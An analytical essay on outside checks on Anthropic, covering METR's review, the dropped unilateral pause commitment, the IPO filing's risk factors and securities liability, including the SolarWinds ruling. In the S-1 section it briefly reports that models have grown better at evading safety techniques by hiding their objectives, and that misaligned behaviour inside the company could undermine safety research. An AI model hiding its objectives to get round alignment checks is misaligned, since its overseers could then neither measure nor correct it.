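Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, some social ties to AI company employees, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

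METR's blunt October review, published while Anthropic held a veto, is evidence against the suspicion that METR would go easy on the company. Gyges's point about authority is stronger. If METR learned that a safeguard had failed, it could tell Anthropic and publish whatever the company did not redact. If METR's staff went to the attorney general, they would not get the protection that SB 53 gives a developer's own employees. Illinois audits will have a legal basis from 2028, though the developer will still choose the auditor.

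Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors, can also request an external review of a risk report. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not done so by the August report.

### The commitment to pause

Anthropic's best-known safety promise, made in the Responsible Scaling Policy it published in September 2023, was to pause development if its models became more capable than it could safely handle. The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen this commitment in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe.

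Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed the unilateral commitment. The company now publishes a set of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress toward them. It also publishes regular risk reports, including the one METR reviewed.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense when competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic argues that if the more careful developers stop, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Time reported that the new policy still included a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

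The argument has some force, since a pause by one company might delay a dangerous technology very little. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise. The biggest change since then was the increased cost of keeping it. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical essay, notes that the company was worth around $4 billion when it made the promise. By the third quarter of 2026, it was taking in four times that amount in three months.

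Nathan Calvin of Encode criticized the change and Anthropic's decision to write a second, weaker policy, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Calvin said the second policy has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. According to the summary of Amodei's reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as strict safeguards against biological weapons, and said he was proud of the company's overall record.

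Chris Painter of METR had a different worry. He told Time in February that without a fixed point at which a company must stop, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm.

The law gave none of these critics a way to enforce the promise, because Anthropic wrote the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntarily. California can penalize the company for breaking a different document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic uses to meet SB 53. The change to the policy also wasn't deceptive, since the company announced it. A reader who had relied on the old version, such as an employee who joined because of it, could complain or leave.

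The promise did bind Anthropic weakly while it lasted. Breaking it secretly would have risked a leak and a claim of deception, so the company had to change it in public and explain why. To bind itself for longer, Anthropic could have promised a year's notice before weakening the policy, or put the commitment in a contract that it couldn't change without another party's consent, as banks do when they write conditions into a loan. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, includes a changelog, so outsiders can at least follow the revisions.

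### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic sent the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a confidential draft of its registration statement on June 1, according to a notice by Anthropic (2026). The public version came out on October 26. When a company submits a confidential draft, the SEC's staff can question it about its disclosures before investors see them, but they don't decide whether the business is safe or the shares are a good investment.

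The section on risks runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, as Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes several passages that bear on safety:

- Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".
- Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its safety research, so misaligned behavior inside the company could undermine that work.
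- Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".
- The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The warning about measurement resembles METR's doubt that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had mentioned similar limitations in the risk report, but only to qualify the conclusion that the risk was low. In the prospectus, it presents them as warnings to potential investors and has a legal incentive to make them prominent.

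Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows Anthropic, found the filing too mild in his close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He thought the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, played down the danger and tried to sound normal. Nolan, who called the disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public, was using a different standard. The warnings are extreme for a prospectus, but they are mild next to Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI destroys humanity, because a phrase like "could pose" fits a chance of one in a million just as well.

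In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic promises in the filing to keep the embedded evaluators but to slow development only if the whole industry does. Investors should therefore not expect Anthropic to pause alone, which fits the February change.

The filing concentrates on harm to shareholders because the SEC requires a company to describe the main factors that make its shares a risky investment. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus for the public. Under the present rules, Anthropic would not have to mention a disaster that hurt many people but cost the company nothing, though it is hard to think of one on that scale that wouldn't also hurt the share price.

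Investors have some leverage over Anthropic because the company will probably need to raise more money. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times as much. Investors could demand better safety evidence before buying shares, but they will have little say afterward because a special class of shares leaves the founders largely in control.

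### Liability for a prospectus

When buyers sue over a false registration statement under section 11 of the Securities Act, directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves, as accountants can, by showing that they investigated reasonably. The company does not have this defense, and the Supreme Court described its liability in *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983) as "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements".

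Suppose someone buys 1,000 shares in the offering at $100 each. Anthropic then admits that the prospectus described its monitoring in a materially wrong way, and the price is $70 when the buyer sues. The claim starts at $30,000, but drops to $20,000 if Anthropic proves that $10 of the per-share fall came from a slump in all technology shares. The buyer usually doesn't need to have read the prospectus, whereas the hospital would have to show that it relied on a vendor's SOC 2 report.

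The banks' defense gives them a reason to investigate the company. They can interview its safety staff, ask to see unredacted reports and refuse to sell the shares if the findings don't satisfy them. The banks' customers never see this evidence but benefit if the banks use it well.

A conclusion such as "the risk is low" is an opinion, which is harder to challenge in court than a statement of fact. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare* (2015), an honest opinion that turns out to be wrong isn't a false statement. The opinion can still mislead if the company omits facts about the basis for it that a reasonable investor would expect to know. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. If Anthropic told investors that it believed catastrophic risk was low, it would be safer also disclosing that a reviewer with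 access to the internal report had found its methods far from adequate.

Warnings can also mislead. In 2023, a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Facebook over a filing that said users' data could be misused, when it already had been. The court covers California, where Anthropic has its headquarters, so Anthropic can't safely describe its models breaking into outsiders' systems as only a possibility.

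Before the filing came out, The State of AI, an online publication, argued that Anthropic would give plaintiffs' lawyers an admission if it described the danger as its own staff do, but would contradict Evan Hubinger if it played the danger down. Hubinger leads some of Anthropic's alignment research and had spoken publicly about the risk.

Candor with investors is less dangerous than that suggests, since they can't easily say a company misled them about a risk it described. The admission would be more useful to someone injured by a model, as evidence that Anthropic knew of the danger. The same statement can therefore protect the company from one audience while exposing it to another, as in Farrell and Gibbons's two-audience model.

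Section 11 applies only to the registration statement. An investor misled by Anthropic's risk reports, policies or blog posts, which are separate documents, would normally have to rely on the general law against securities fraud. *SEC v. SolarWinds* is the closest precedent for such a claim.

### The SolarWinds ruling

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells software for managing computer networks. Russian government hackers inserted malicious code into updates to its main product, Orion, and about 18,000 customers received the updates. The company disclosed the attack in December 2020, and its share price fell by about a quarter in two days.

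SolarWinds had kept a "Security Statement" on its website since late 2017, mainly for customers who wanted to know whether its products were safe to buy. In it, the company said that it enforced strong passwords and gave employees only the access they needed. In October 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, alleging that the company had routinely given employees far too much access and had broken its own password rules. One password was "solarwinds123". In a 2018 internal presentation, Brown had said that the company's security left critical assets "very vulnerable".

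SolarWinds argued that it had written the statement for customers, not investors. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer, of the federal district court in Manhattan, rejected that argument because anyone, including investors, could read the statement on the public website. He thought security was plainly important to the value of a company that sold software to customers who cared so much about it.

He dismissed most of the rest of the case:

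| Statement | Main intended readers | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Security Statement, on passwords and access | Customers | The fraud claim could go ahead |
| Press releases, blog posts and podcasts praising the company's security | Customers and the general public | Too vague to be fraud |
| Warnings about cyberattacks in SEC filings | Investors | Adequate, so no fraud |
| First SEC filing about the Orion attack | Investors | Not misleading |

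So the statements written for investors held up under scrutiny, but the one written for customers became the basis of an investor-fraud claim. The customer statement was easier to challenge because it made a specific claim about limiting access, which someone can check, whereas a general warning that hackers might get in is almost always true.

Engelmayer also rejected the SEC's attempt to treat poor cybersecurity as a failure of accounting controls. That limits the agency's ability to use securities law to regulate companies' safety practices, as opposed to their statements about safety.

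The ruling came before trial, so the judge had to assume that the SEC's allegations were true. Nobody ever proved that the Security Statement was false. On November 20, 2025, the SEC dropped the whole case against SolarWinds and Brown. It gave no detailed reason and said the decision didn't necessarily reflect its position on any other case. Other judges can still follow the ruling, but they don't have to, because it came from a trial court.

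Investors had also sued SolarWinds in Texas, where the judge let most of their claims proceed. The company settled in 2022 for $26 million. Anthropic's future shareholders could bring a similar suit even if the SEC took no action.

### How far the ruling would reach Anthropic

Anthropic's risk reports are as public as the Security Statement was. The company would struggle to argue that safety is unimportant to its shareholders after writing them 94 pages about risk. A claim could therefore probably overcome the objection that the company had addressed the reports to the public.

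The wording of each statement would matter more. A description of what the company's monitoring covers is a checkable fact, like a password policy. "The risk is low" is an opinion, and a roadmap of safety goals is a plan that Anthropic can change. The dropped commitment to pause would be a poor basis for a lawsuit, because investors who bought after February 2026 could read that Anthropic had dropped it.

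METR's finding about monitoring looks more promising for a plaintiff, but it shows only that the public evidence gave too favorable an impression. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone isn't fraud under the SEC's main antifraud rule, but a half-truth can be. Shareholders would have to show that something Anthropic published about its monitoring was misleading without the withheld examples. Anthropic could reply that it had labeled the report redacted.

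Investors would also have to prove that the company knew the impression was false or was reckless about it. METR's review could help both sides. It gave Anthropic notice of the problem from October 20, so repeating the same description afterward would look worse. But investors can't easily claim that Anthropic hid a problem that a well-known evaluator had already published.

Investors would recover only what they lost on their shares. The money would come largely from the company, and so partly from its other shareholders, and a person harmed by a misaligned model would get none of it.
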